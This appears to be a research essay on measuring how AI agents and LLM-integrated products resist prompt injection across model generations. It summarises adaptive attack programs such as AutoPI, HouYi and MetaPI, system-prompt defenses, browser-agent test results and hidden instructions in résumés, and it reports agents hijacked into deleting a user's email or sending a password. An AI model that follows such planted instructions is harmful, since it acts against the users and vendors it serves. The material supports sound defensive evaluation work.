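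The newest, Hazard Hunt, ran from 16 to 27 November 2026 and included 24 models. Participants succeeded in 0.3% of attempts on OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra, the hardest model to break, and in 11.4% on Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, the easiest. They attacked all the models directly, so none had the advantage of facing only attacks transferred from other models. But Gray Swan gives one rate per model for the whole challenge, and it's not clear how much of the challenge concerns prompt injection.

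A new round gives a fair comparison of the models in it, but results from different rounds are not directly comparable. Terra's 0.3% in November doesn't show that it is more robust than Opus 4.5, which had 0.5% in the original Arena, because the scenarios, the participants and the attacks they knew were all different. Kolter told TechCrunch that attackers are becoming more sophisticated, so Opus 4.5 would probably do worse today than it did then. To measure progress, the organizers would have to include an older model in each new round. Even then, the newer models would look a little better than they are, because participants would already know from earlier rounds what works on the older one.

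### Near-zero rates that did not last

An adaptive attacker studies the system being tested and revises the attack until it works. Governments and academic researchers showed in 2025 how much difference this makes.

In January of that year, the US AI Safety Institute, which later became CAISI, reported its own agent-hijacking tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in AgentDojo's simulated environments. The strongest attack that came with the benchmark succeeded 11% of the time, while the strongest new attack that expert testers developed succeeded 81%. On a group of particularly harmful tasks, making 25 attempts instead of one raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%.

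*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) examined 12 defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most of which had originally been reported to have attack success rates near zero. According to Damianakis and Psounis, attackers who adapted to the defense succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Attacks succeeded at least 95% of the time against four of the injection defenses, including MELON and Meta-SecAlign. In another 2025 study, adaptive attackers with access to the model's internal workings succeeded more than half the time against each of the eight agent defenses tested.

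These results show that a model can resist nearly every attack in a fixed set and still have almost no resistance to a determined attacker. They concern older models, so they don't show that current ones are equally weak.

More recent training has narrowed the gap. Help Net Security reports that ready-made attacks succeeded less than 0.5% of the time, on average, against the small models that He and colleagues trained with PIPETTE. Attackers who kept revising their text succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 hard tasks, so part of the difference between the two rates comes from the tasks. But 10% is still far below the success rates of 90% or more in 2025.

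### A program that adapts its attacks

Damianakis and Psounis built AutoPI, a program that can turn a benchmark with fixed attacks into an adaptive test. It uses a catalogue of 132 ways to construct an injection, grouped into 34 techniques and six classes.

For each scenario, AutoPI first tries a fixed attack. A language model called the generator then writes one injection for each of the 132 catalogue entries, fitted to the user's task and the attacker's goal. After every attempt, the benchmark's own check determines whether the attack succeeded. When an injection fails, a judge model uses the record of the run to explain why, and the generator revises the injection based on that explanation, up to three times. This allows at most 529 attempts per scenario (one fixed attack, 132 first drafts and 396 revisions), and AutoPI stops at the first success. In another setting, it does not use the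 catalogue and instead revises the fixed attack, for up to 600 attempts.

The researchers tested two recent models in AgentDojo: Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3.6-35B on nearly all of the 949 pairs of user and injected tasks, and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 on a sample of 97 pairs. They also ran AutoPI on the 41 Arena scenarios, but only against Qwen. For comparison, they ran two attackers that need preparation. PIMiner builds a library of strategies by practicing on a model, and Climbing the Hill trains an attacker by reinforcement learning. The table gives the share or number of scenarios in which each attacker succeeded at least once, with the maximum number of attempts per scenario in brackets.

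| Attacker | Qwen3.6-35B, AgentDojo | Claude Haiku 5.5, AgentDojo | Qwen3.6-35B, Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo's fixed attack | 10.4% (1) | 4 of 97 (1) | 0 of 41 (1) |
| AutoPI, catalogue only | 24.4% (133) | 5 of 97 (133) | 11 of 41 (133) |
| AutoPI, catalogue and revisions | 42.9% (529) | 6 of 97 (529) | 14 of 41 (529) |
| AutoPI, revisions of the fixed attack | 68.2% (601) | 6 of 97 (601) | 11 of 41 (350) |
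| PIMiner | 57.3% (32) | 5 of 97 (up to 200) | 16 of 41 (65) |
| Climbing the Hill | 84.1% (41) | 5 of 97 (100) | 15 of 41 (100) |

The attempts do not all take the same amount of computing power. On Qwen, the researchers set the budgets for PIMiner and Climbing the Hill so that these methods, including their training, used about as much computing power as AutoPI's full run of 529 attempts.

The fixed attack hijacked Qwen3.6-35B in 10.4% of the scenarios, but the two most successful adaptive attackers did so in 68.2% and 84.1%. Extra attempts don't account for all of the increase, since the trained attacker behind Climbing the Hill succeeded in 42.6% of scenarios on its first try. Judged on the fixed attack alone, Qwen would look fairly safe compared with GPT-4o-mini, an older model for which another study measured 30.7% in a somewhat different setup.

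The Arena results for Qwen are even more lopsided. AgentDojo's fixed attack failed in all 41 scenarios, but AutoPI hijacked the model in 14 of them. A tester using only the fixed attack would have reported a perfect score. Qwen3.6-35B was also the generator, the simulator of the agent's tools and the judge in those runs, so a second judge from another developer would make the exact counts more reliable.

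### Claude Haiku 5.5

Haiku 5.5 held up far better. The fixed attack hijacked it in four of the 97 scenarios, and AutoPI's full search added only two more after about 44,500 runs. Combining the successes from both of AutoPI's settings gives seven hijacked scenarios.

According to the paper's abstract, AutoPI achieved a 20% to 50% higher attack success rate against Haiku 5.5 than the other adaptive attackers. AutoPI succeeded in six scenarios, compared with five each for PIMiner and Climbing the Hill, and in six compared with four for AutoDojo on the 57 scenarios AutoDojo supports. A difference of one or two scenarios is too small to show which attacker is better. The table does show that every attacker had a low success rate. AutoPI's six successes in 97 scenarios give a 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 13%.

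The fixed attack also made the two models look closer than they are. The sample for Haiku contained fewer tasks from AgentDojo's office environment, where attacks succeed least often, so the fairest comparison leaves that environment out:

| Attack, office tasks excluded | Qwen3.6-35B | Claude Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo's fixed attack | 24.6% | 7.0% |
| AutoPI, revisions of the fixed attack | 86.9% | 10.5% |

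Fixed attacks succeeded three and a half times as often on Qwen as on Haiku, and adaptive attacks about eight times as often. A test that uses only fixed attacks can therefore understate a more robust model's advantage as well as a less robust model's weakness.

This is encouraging evidence that a recent model can resist attacks written specifically for it. It doesn't show how much Haiku has improved, because Damianakis and Psounis did not run the same attackers on an older Haiku. The best comparison of two generations under adaptive attack is still Anthropic's own, in which Gray Swan's Shade program succeeded far less often on Opus 5 than on Opus 4.8. Damianakis and Psounis couldn't afford to attack the strongest models, such as Opus 5.5 or GPT-6.

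The test may also overstate Haiku's robustness for several reasons. AgentDojo has been public since 2024, so a developer could have trained a model on its tasks. AutoPI changes only the attack text, not where it appears in the outside content, and it doesn't search for effective strings of meaningless characters. The generator is a mid-sized open model, and a stronger one might find attacks that it missed.

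An attack can also do better on scenarios that were used to develop it. PIMiner's library was built on 20 of the 41 Arena scenarios. On those 20, PIMiner hijacked Qwen in seven, while AutoPI's full search succeeded in four. On the other 21, AutoPI succeeded in ten and PIMiner in nine. The numbers are small, but attacks, like defenses, should probably be scored on scenarios that weren't used to develop them.

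### What an adaptive attacker can miss

Adaptive tests can also overstate resistance, because an attacker rewarded only for success tends to repeat whatever worked before, as He and colleagues found with RL-Hammer and PISmith. Climbing the Hill hijacked Qwen more often than any other attacker, but over 99% of its successful attacks used the same technique. AutoPI had the same problem when it only revised the fixed attack. With 529 attempts, that version succeeded in 67.0% of the AgentDojo scenarios using 20 of the 34 techniques, while the full search succeeded in 42.9% using 31.

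Damianakis and Psounis express the consequence as an inequality. Let *R*_c be the share of scenarios in which a model survives the best attacker who may use only class *c* of techniques. If a test covers the classes in a set *S*, which is part of the full set *C*, then

min *R*_c over *S* ≥ min *R*_c over *C*.

A test measures a model's resistance to the most effective attack class it includes. That result matches the model's resistance to an attacker who can pick any class only if the test happens to include the most effective class overall. Suppose a model survives in 95% of scenarios against one class, 90% against another and 40% against a third. A test that omits the third class would give a result of 90% instead of 40%.

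Damianakis and Psounis cite a real case from Google's safety report on Gemini 4 Argon. Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood 150 attempts by a general adaptive attacker in 60% of the scenarios. When Google restricted the attacker to one family of techniques, the model withstood it in only 36%. The general attacker could have used the same techniques, so its search had evidently missed attacks available to it. The 60% figure therefore overstated the model's resistance, even though the test was adaptive.

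Two results suggest that training a model against some attacks, such as those in a benchmark, can also leave it more vulnerable to others. Anthropic's system card for Opus 5.5 reports that training the model to recognize injections in tool results made early versions more likely to follow instructions planted in text a user had pasted into the chat. In a separate experiment, researchers added attacks built on only two templates to a model's defensive training, and the success rate of an unfamiliar family of attacks rose from 25.7% to 30.7%.

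Damianakis and Psounis also replayed attacks that had worked on Qwen, trying each one once, unchanged, on the same model behind three protective systems. In the 351 scenarios that all three systems support, between 2.6% and 8.3% of the attacks still worked, depending on the system. The researchers describe these rates as lower bounds because AutoPI did not adapt to the protection. The rates first reported for the defenses that Nasr and colleagues examined were of the same kind, measured before anyone had adapted attacks to those defenses.

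### New tasks as well as new attacks

AutoPI generates new attacks for existing scenarios, while *METAPI* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) also generates new scenarios by converting tests of usefulness into tests of security. Developers update ordinary agent benchmarks quickly. For example, Terminal-Bench, which tests agents in a computer terminal, went from version 2.0 to 4.0 in 2026. AgentDojo, by comparison, has 97 user tasks in four simple simulations.

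MetaPI first records each step an agent takes to complete a task without any attack. A language model then works out which steps were necessary and who controls each piece of text the agent read. It picks a place where an outsider could plausibly write something and proposes a goal for the attack. Next, an optimization program searches for text that achieves the goal. Finally, MetaPI puts the text into the original environment and reruns the agent to check that the attack works.

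Choosing the goal is the difficult part, because some outsiders have a legitimate role in the task. A job applicant may describe their own qualifications in a CV, and an employer should expect that description to influence an assistant that screens applications. Exaggerating the qualifications is dishonest but not prompt injection, whereas telling the assistant to recommend hiring the applicant is prompt injection because that decision belongs to the employer. MetaPI therefore accepts a goal only if it goes beyond what the writer of the text has the authority to claim or decide. A stranger whose email turns up in a search has no such authority, so any attempt they make to redirect the agent counts as an attack.

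In one example, the user asks an agent to request money from friends who haven't paid for dinner. Stephen has paid, and he controls the note attached to his payment. An attack in that note could make the agent ask Jamie, who hasn't paid, for $300 instead of $31, which changes an action the agent was going to take anyway. It could also make the agent send Stephen the user's password, which adds an action. A test that checks only for extra actions would miss the $300 request.

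The researchers applied MetaPI to Terminal-Bench, a personal-assistant benchmark and a customer-service benchmark, using models from five families. They assumed a strong attacker who may know the model, the defense and sometimes the user's task, but must plant the text before the run begins. None of the defenses they tested, including MELON and Meta-SecAlign, was consistently both secure and useful. This agrees with the earlier results from adaptive attacks and extends them to tasks the defenses were not designed for.

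*AgentDyn*, a benchmark from February 2026, makes the tasks less predictable in another way. The agent has to plan as it goes, and some of the outside instructions it meets are legitimate and necessary. Dhouib and colleagues' RAISED training, which used neither benchmark's tasks, cut the attack success rate against Gemma 4 to under 2% in both AgentDojo and AgentDyn. The gain carried over to new tasks, although the attacks in both tests were fixed. The older SecAlign++ training made the model about as secure in AgentDyn, but it reduced performance on ordinary tasks more than twice as much there as in AgentDojo.

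Whether models keep their ranking when the attacks change depends mostly on how far apart they are in robustness. Haiku 5.5 did better than Qwen3.6-35B against every attacker that Damianakis and Psounis tried. In *BrowseSafe++*, GPT-5.5 was ahead of Claude Sonnet 5 on the first, fixed attack but well behind after 64 adaptive attempts. The Arena's ranking also changed in places when Dziemian and colleagues replayed the attacks. The Claude models stayed at the top, but Gemini 2.5 Pro, by far the easiest model to hijack when people attacked it directly, did better on the replays than Qwen3 VL and Nova 1 Premier.

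## Do whole applications improve, or only the models inside them?

Most of the tests described so far put a model into a harness that researchers built. A finished product's robustness also depends on the vendor's system prompt, tools and safeguards, so it can improve while the model stays the same, or decline after an upgrade to a better model.

### Attacks on 36 live products

In *Prompt Injection attack against LLM-integrated Applications*, Liu, Deng and colleagues (2023) attacked products then on the market. They first tried attacks from earlier research on ten products, including chatbots, writing assistants and a tool that helps people make decisions. The attacks failed completely on seven. Two of the other three were chatbots, and the attacks only got them to answer simple questions, which chatbots are meant to do anyway.

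The attacks failed mainly because of the applications' design rather than their models. The decision tool rephrased whatever the user typed and then listed its pros and cons, so it treated an injected command as another decision to analyze. Other products accepted only certain formats or cut off responses that took too long. These features mostly served other purposes, but they also stopped crude attacks.

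The researchers then built HouYi, a program that adapts its attack to the product. HouYi first uses the product normally and has a language model work out what the product does and what format it expects. It then writes an injection in three parts: an ordinary request, text that separates it from what follows, and the attacker's request. If the injection fails, HouYi rewrites it.

Liu, Deng and colleagues tested HouYi on the original ten products and 26 more. They had five goals: to make the product reveal its hidden prompt, write unrelated code, add a phrase of the attacker's choice to its response, write a spam email, and persuade users to give their age. They tried each attack five times, checked the results by hand and did not count server errors as successes. At least one goal succeeded on 31 of the 36 products (86%). On 27 of those 31, every attempt at every applicable goal succeeded.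 Ten vendors confirmed the problem, including the maker of the note-taking app Notion.

The 86% figure probably overstates the rate of security flaws. In the first round, the researchers dismissed the two chatbots' answers as normal behavior, but in the second they counted the same chatbots as vulnerable, partly for writing code on request. The 13 products that revealed a hidden prompt are stronger evidence, although a model can make up a plausible prompt, and only the vendor can check whether it is real.

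The products' owners would have suffered most of the damage. For example, the researchers calculated that an attacker could run up $259 a day in model fees on Parea, a free tool for improving prompts, by using it for other work.

Three of the five products that resisted used specialized models. The fourth processed the model's output in many steps, and the fifth combined a language model with speech generation. The researchers don't credit any of this resistance to a newer general-purpose model.

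These results describe products as they were in 2023. Liu, Deng and colleagues warned that some of the flaws might soon be impossible to reproduce, because vendors were adding protection and changing the underlying models, and they promised to monitor this. If someone retested the surviving products and found that fewer were vulnerable, that would be good evidence that whole applications had improved, but it wouldn't show whether the models or the vendors' other changes were responsible.

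### Real prompts outside the real products

Testers can avoid attacking live products by copying only their system prompts. *Rethinking Assessments of Prompt Injection Attacks* (Cui, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 prompts from public collections of custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that people set up for particular purposes, and seven laboratory tasks, such as detecting spam. Only the 30 prompts come from real applications, although the abstract describes all 37 that way. The researchers ran those prompts without the live products' tools and safeguards.

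They combined each of the 37 with 185 injected tasks and 21 ways of wording the attack, for a total of 143,745 queries. GPT-4o-mini classified an attack as successful if the response was relevant to the injected task and wasn't a refusal. Its judgments matched human labels 92% of the time.

With the small version of Llama 3 as the model, 32.04% of attacks on the custom GPT prompts succeeded, compared with 11.86% of those on the laboratory tasks. The researchers attribute the difference to how open-ended the real prompts are. Attacks succeeded about 63% of the time against the most vulnerable application, a virtual girlfriend that will talk about anything, and about 6% of the time against the spam detector, which may answer only "spam" or "not spam".

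Some of this difference depends on how success is defined. One successful attack made the virtual girlfriend analyze electric car sales, which it might reasonably have done if the user had asked. But when the request comes from a stranger's web page, the user loses control of the conversation, so tests on laboratory tasks probably underestimate the risk in products with a broad purpose. A vendor who turned a spam detector into a general assistant could raise its ASR without changing the model.

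In an appendix, Cui and colleagues repeated the test with GPT-5-mini, a newer model from the developer of GPT-4o-mini. The last four figures for GPT-4o-mini are calculated from the paper's detailed results and may be off by about half a point.

| Cases | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| All cases | 16.6% | 24.2% |
| Laboratory tasks | 6.5% | 6.6% |
| Prompts from custom GPTs | 19.6% | 28.3% |
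| Harmless injected tasks | 27.6% | 43.1% |
| Harmful injected tasks | 8.0% | 10.3% |

Applications with the same prompts were easier to hijack when they ran on the newer model. The whole increase came from the custom GPT prompts, so a test that used only the laboratory tasks would have shown no difference between the two models. Most of the increase came from harmless injected tasks, which refusal training does little to stop.

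This result comes from one pair of small models, and the judge's errors could account for part of the gap. In INFUSE, the test of agents in a computer terminal, GPT-5 Nano was compromised much less often than GPT-4o-mini. Still, the appendix result shows that a vendor can't assume an upgrade will make an existing product safer, even when the model and prompt come from the same company's platform.

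### Warnings in the system prompt

The simplest safeguard is an instruction in the system prompt to ignore unrelated requests, but how well it works depends on the model. When Cui and colleagues added such an instruction, the attack success rate fell by about a fifth on Llama 3 (from 29.87% to 24.33%) and by about two-thirds on GPT-4o-mini (from 19.25% to 6.25%). A better model can therefore improve a product by making an existing safeguard more effective, and a test of the model alone would miss that gain.

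Another safeguard encoded all outside text so the model could tell it apart from trusted instructions. It cut Llama 3's attack success rate to 0.08%, but mainly because the model often couldn't decode the text and gave meaningless responses.

To find out how many vendors write in a defense of this kind, Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis (2026), in *Configuration, Not Conscience*, analyzed 407 system prompts from 62 vendors. They searched for five techniques:

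- telling the model not to reveal its prompt
- ranking the sources of instructions
- labeling outside text as data
- telling the model to ignore instructions inside that text
- telling it to refuse jailbreaks

They found at least one technique at 35 vendors (56%), but about 20 of those only told the model to keep its prompt secret. That instruction doesn't stop an assistant from forwarding a security code, and most of these prompts had leaked anyway. Only seven vendors, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, combined three or more techniques.

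These counts are rough. Most of the prompts are unverified leaks or reconstructions, and the researchers searched them for typical phrases, so they could have missed defenses with unusual wording. Vendors may also rely on filters or permissions that don't appear in the prompt. But the results give little reason to think that most vendors have carefully included defenses in their prompts.

The prompts also change with the models. In the prompts Anthropic has published for its Sonnet models, each new release added or removed about 1,300 words on average.

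### Anthropic's browser agent

Anthropic has published results for its browser agent with and without safeguards, which makes it possible to separate the two. The rates come from several tests:

| Test | Model | Safeguards | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, August 2025 | Claude (version not given) | None | 23.6% |
| Pilot, August 2025 | Claude (version not given) | First version | 11.2% |
| Adaptive attacker, November 2025 | Opus 4.5 | Not specified | 1% |
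| Known techniques combined, 2026 | Opus 4.8 | Current configuration | Under 0.08% |
| System card, July 2026 | Sonnet 5 | None | 0.93% |
| System card, July 2026 | Opus 5 | None | 3.7% |
| System card, July 2026 | Opus 5 | Auto Mode | 0% |
| Pilot test repeated, 2026 | Sonnet 5, Opus 5, Fable 5 | No probes or classifiers | 0% |

The three system card results that The Decoder reports are the most useful for separating the model's own resilience from the protection its safeguards add. Auto Mode, a setting in products such as Claude Cowork, adds one safeguard that scans incoming text for hidden instructions before the model reads it and another that blocks dangerous actions before the software carries them out.

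If a company moved from Sonnet 5 without safeguards to Opus 5 with Auto Mode, its ASR in this test would fall from 0.93% to zero, even though attacks succeed four times as often on Opus 5 as on Sonnet 5 when neither has safeguards. A customer who saw only the product's scores might credit the new model with an improvement that came entirely from Auto Mode. The Decoder gives no ASR for Sonnet 5 with Auto Mode, which might also be zero.

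Two imperfect layers can stop nearly all attacks if they fail independently. If each missed 10% of the attacks that would otherwise succeed, Opus 5's 3.7% would fall to 0.037%, or about one attack in 2,700. But the layers may share a weakness. An injection disguised as part of a bill, like the false service charge in the ARGUS example, could get past both more often than calculated.

The August 2025 results also isolate the effect of safeguards. Anthropic tried 123 attacks in 29 scenarios on a pilot version of its Chrome extension. In one attack, an email claimed that the user's messages had to be deleted for security reasons, and Claude deleted them without asking (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Safeguards cut the overall attack success rate from 23.6% to 11.2% on the same attacks. Willison (2025) called 11.2% "still a catastrophic failure rate". These results are for an autonomous mode that Anthropic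 didn't recommend, in which the agent acts without the user's approval.

A newsletter article, *Anthropic Pilots Claude for Chrome with Safety Controls*, also reports that the safeguards cut the success rate of a set of browser-specific attacks from 35.7% to zero. The product's ASR that month was therefore 11.2% or 0%, depending on which attacks were used.

### Which browser results are comparable

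Anthropic changed its test between August and November, so the fall from 23.6% to 1% doesn't measure three months of progress. The November test used an attacker program that tries and combines many techniques known to work. Anthropic tested four models, each with no safeguards, with the old safeguards and with improved ones, so those results can be compared with one another. The 1% for Opus 4.5 comes from the software company WorkOS, which says that the attacker had 100 attempts per environment. Anthropic wrote that this rate "still represents meaningful risk".

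An Anthropic help page gives an attack success rate (ASR) of under 0.08% for Opus 4.8. It describes the test much like the one from November, as a combination of known effective techniques. If the tests and counting rules were the same, the ASR fell by a factor of more than ten in well under a year. But the help page doesn't confirm that they were, and it gives only one rate for the whole configuration, so the model's share of any improvement is unknown.

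The best comparison over time comes from Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available*. Anthropic reran the evaluation it first developed for the pilot on newer models. No attack succeeded against Sonnet 5, Opus 5 or Fable 5, even without the extra detectors. If these are the same 123 attacks that had the original 23.6% success rate, the improvement is very large, and it can't come from those detectors.

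However, Anthropic ran the new test in Claude Cowork's harness, so the surrounding software had changed too. The attacks were also about a year old, which had given Anthropic time to train against them. In the July test, attacks succeeded against both Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 without safeguards. The old evaluation no longer shows a difference between these models, but their results differ fourfold on the newer one. The safest conclusion is that the newer models have learned to resist the attacks of 2025 and still need safeguards against later ones.

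A good result in one product doesn't carry over to another product built on the same model. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment without any safeguards. When the same model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts was 78.6%. Safeguards lowered that chance to 57.1%. These figures don't belong in the browser series because the agent had a different interface, but they show how much a vendor's choice of product can matter compared with its choice of model.

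### A lower success rate with more harm

Even if a new application has a lower ASR than the old one, it can do more damage overall. For one kind of attack,

expected harm = attempts × success rate × damage per success.

If the application faces several kinds of attack, the total is the sum of these products. Each kind needs a separate calculation because a model may often follow an injected instruction to send an email but seldom one to delete files.

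Newer kinds of product tend to raise the first and third factors. Anthropic points out that any web page, embedded document or advertisement a browser agent loads could contain an attack, and that the agent can fill in forms, click buttons and download files.

In a hypothetical example, an older accounting assistant summarizes 1,000 invoices a month, and its successor reads 10,000 emails, attachments and web pages and can also pay bills. In both cases, 1% of the documents contain an attack.

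| | Older assistant | Newer assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Documents read per month | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Attempts | 10 | 100 |
| Success rate | 10% | 1% |
| Successful attacks per month | 1 | 1 |
| Damage per success | $200 | $5,000 |
| Expected harm per month | $200 | $5,000 |

The newer assistant is ten times as resistant to each attack but does 25 times as much harm. Attacks on it would have to succeed only 0.04% of the time for it to do as little harm as the older one.

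Its vendor could also limit the damage by making the assistant ask the user for approval before paying more than $500. If the user always noticed a false payment, a successful attack would cost at most $500, and the expected harm would be no more than $500 a month. The ASR would still be 1% if testers counted only what the model tried to do. But users who see many such requests may approve some without reading them, which would reduce the saving.

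The formula treats attempts as fixed, but attackers respond to what they can gain. An assistant that can pay bills is a more attractive target than one that writes summaries, so the share of hostile documents would probably rise after the upgrade. The company might still be right to accept the risk and upgrade if the newer assistant saves it far more than $5,000 a month in work, but those savings wouldn't make the application more robust.

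### How often job applicants try it

The number of attempts is hard to estimate because users may never notice an attack. In *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) counted them in one real application by checking 196,682 résumés from the recruitment platform hireEZ for hidden text like the white line in the CV example.

Their detector first looks for signs of hidden text, such as tiny letters or text in the background color. A language model then checks whether the hidden text is a deliberate attempt to influence automated screening. The detector flagged 2,030 résumés, or about 1%. The researchers call this a lower bound because the detector may miss some cases, but their manual checks suggest that about 14% of the flagged résumés were false alarms, which would reduce the share to about 0.9%. They found no hidden text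 in 100 résumés that had passed two detectors, but a sample that small could easily miss a problem affecting one résumé in 100.

More than 90% of the flagged résumés contained no instructions. Their hidden text consisted of lists of skills, invented experience or requirements copied from the job advertisement. Some applicants hid such text as early as 2019, when they were targeting ordinary keyword search. Most security tests use a definition of prompt injection that excludes this kind of text. The published shares imply that about 140 résumés contained hidden instructions, or roughly one in 1,400.

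Training a model to ignore instructions in outside text therefore wouldn't address most of the manipulation in this application. Once software has extracted the text, a hidden list of skills looks the same as a visible one. In a test, two general-purpose injection detectors found only 5% and 7% of the manipulated résumés. A third found 87%, but more than 99% of its alarms were false. The tailored detector works better because it checks how the text appears on the page. HireEZ has added this detector to its product, an improvement that tests of the model alone wouldn't measure.

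The résumé data also show why a falling rate can be misleading. In the more recent of two datasets, the share of flagged résumés fell from about 1.5% in July 2024 to about 1.0% in late 2025. *Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools*, a Duke University article (Kingery, 2026), reports that the estimated number of such résumés rose sevenfold over the same period. If both figures are right, the total number of résumés must have grown about tenfold. A screening tool that had halved attackers' success rate in those 17 months would still have let through three and a half times as many attacks.

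To avoid harming applicants, Zhang and colleagues didn't test whether the hidden text improved anyone's chances. People make the final screening decisions at hireEZ, which limits the damage. Experiments on similar tasks suggest that whether hidden text works depends on the kind of text. *This is an Excellent Paper* (Wanjura, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026) reports about 40,000 grading trials, in which simple injections barely affected most leading models, but GPT-4o mini was highly susceptible. Gemini 3 Pro was an exception among the newer models because it was susceptible to wordy injections in longer papers. A company that still screens résumés with an old, small model would probably gain some protection against hidden instructions by upgrading.

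Hidden self-praise may be harder to stop. Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, added promotional text to résumés without adding qualifications. The text reliably improved an applicant's rank when the candidates were similar and few used it. When the candidates differed more in quality, it helped less on average but occasionally put a weaker candidate ahead of a stronger one.

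## How should two generations of an application be compared?

To compare two generations of an application fairly, the tester runs the same attacks against both, gives the attacker the same number of attempts on each, and reports how much ordinary work each one completes. If the vendor changed both the model and the safeguards, the tester also needs to test two mixed versions, one with only the new model and one with only the new safeguards, to explain any improvement.

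### Four versions of one product

Suppose that a new release of an email assistant has a new model and new safeguards, including a system prompt that labels outside text as data. A tester runs the same attacks on all four combinations and gets these invented attack success rates (ASRs):

| | Old safeguards | New safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 20% | 15% |
| New model | 16% | 2% |

The ASR fell by 18 percentage points from the old release to the new one. The new model alone lowered it by 4 points and the new safeguards alone by 5. The other 9 points appeared only when the vendor combined the two, perhaps because the new model follows the labels and the old one mostly ignores them. Similarly, a warning in the system prompt helped GPT-4o-mini far more than Llama 3 in Cui and colleagues' tests.

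A tester who skipped one of the mixed versions would misjudge how much each change contributed. Without the result for the new model on old safeguards, the tester would see the ASR fall from 20% to 15% with the new safeguards and then to 2% with the new model, so the model would seem to account for 13 points. If the tester instead skipped the old model on new safeguards, the ASR would fall from 20% to 16% to 2%, and the safeguards would seem to account for 14 points. The new release's ASR can't be predicted from the other three results either. If each change removed the same share of successful attacks with or without the other change, the ASR would be 20% × 0.8 × 0.75, or 12%, instead of 2%.

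A customer choosing between the two releases can ignore the mixed versions, because nobody sells them. They matter to a vendor considering keeping the cheaper old model and adding only the new safeguards, and to anyone who wants to cite the product as evidence about newer models. Testing them can also be slightly unfair, because a developer may have tuned the new model for the new prompt. Outside testers often can't build them, because a hosted service doesn't let them remove its safeguards.

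### The same work and the same powers

All four versions should have the same tools, tasks and permissions. If only the new assistant can pay bills, every attempt to steal money through a false bill will fail against the old one because it can't pay. Including those attacks would make the new assistant look worse for a reason unrelated to how it treats instructions, so the tester should switch off the payment tool for the main comparison.

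The new assistant then needs a separate test with every tool and permission that customers will get. There is no old score to compare the result with, but the test shows what an attacker could do to the product on sale.

The tester should also report each version's utility with and without attacks. Otherwise, a new filter that blocks half the user's mail could be mistaken for an improvement.

### Equal chances for the attacker

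Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examine a published comparison of two jailbreaking methods on a Llama 2 chat model. One method succeeded 89% of the time and the other 31%, but the first could choose the best of 392 responses to each request, while the second got only one. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to comparing two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one.

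They also sent 160 supposedly harmful requests to the smallest Llama 2 chat model 50 times each, at a high temperature and with no jailbreak. For 83% of the requests, at least one response counted as a success. In an earlier study that used the same requests but a different judge, the best jailbreak reached 88% on that model. Much of an attack's apparent success can therefore come from repeated attempts.

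A comparison of two generations would be unfair if specialists spent a month attacking the old application and an afternoon attacking the new one. Each system should face the same number of attempts, equally skilled attackers and the same computing budget. Rankings can reverse as attempts increase, so the tester should report the attack success rate (ASR) after one attempt and after several larger numbers of attempts.

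Both applications should be tested in two rounds. In the first, testers run the same set of attacks on both, chosen without trying them on either application, for example by selecting them on unrelated models. Selecting attacks on the old application would bias the comparison against it. In the second round, attackers adapt to each application separately, because a fixed set can miss weaknesses that only the new one has. Testers can then try each attack that succeeds in the second round on the other application to see which weaknesses the two share.

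The fixed set should also contain attacks of different strengths. Kaur (2026) shows in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that a high success rate doesn't make an attack informative. Suppose an attack hijacks a vulnerable application 90% of the time and a robust one 10% of the time. If it fails once, the odds that the tested application is robust are multiplied by nine (0.9/0.1). If it hijacks the robust application 85% of the time, one failure multiplies the odds by only 1.5, and even five failures multiply them by less than eight. An attack that nearly always fails on both applications is just as uninformative.

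Both rounds of testing should cover every surface an outsider can reach, since a model that resists injections in tool output may follow them in tool descriptions. But testing more surfaces means making more comparisons, and some may show a difference by chance. Among 20 independent comparisons of two equally robust applications, the chance of at least one "significant" result at the usual 5% level is 64%. The tester should therefore choose the main comparison before seeing any results.

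Using the same judge on both applications doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks succeed 50% of the time on each of two systems, and the judge classifies 80% of the responses from each correctly. Yet it reports success rates of 46% for one system and 60% for the other, because it misses more successful attacks on the first and counts more failed attacks as successes on the second. This can happen in practice. Other researchers found that their judges often mistook one type of safe response from Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but rarely made this error with other models. A tester should have people check a sample of runs from each application and report the judge's errors for each separately.

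### What a clean result can prove

No attacks succeeded in the 129 scenarios of Anthropic's browser test of Claude Opus 5. If the scenarios are independent, the 95% upper confidence limit on the true success rate is about 2.3%. This is the value of *p* at which (1 − *p*)¹²⁹, the chance of seeing no successes, falls to 5%. Dividing three by the number of scenarios gives a quick approximation.

The usual textbook interval gives a badly wrong answer here. It adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, where the standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) and *p* is the measured rate. With no successes, that is zero, and the interval shrinks to exactly 0%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found in simulations that such intervals are also too narrow on small tests with other results. With 100 cases, intervals meant to contain the true rate 95% of the time did so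 only 92.5% of the time. They recommend the Wilson interval, which runs from 0% to 2.9% for the 129 scenarios, or a Bayesian interval. (The Wilson limit is higher than 2.3% mainly because the interval allows for error in both directions.)

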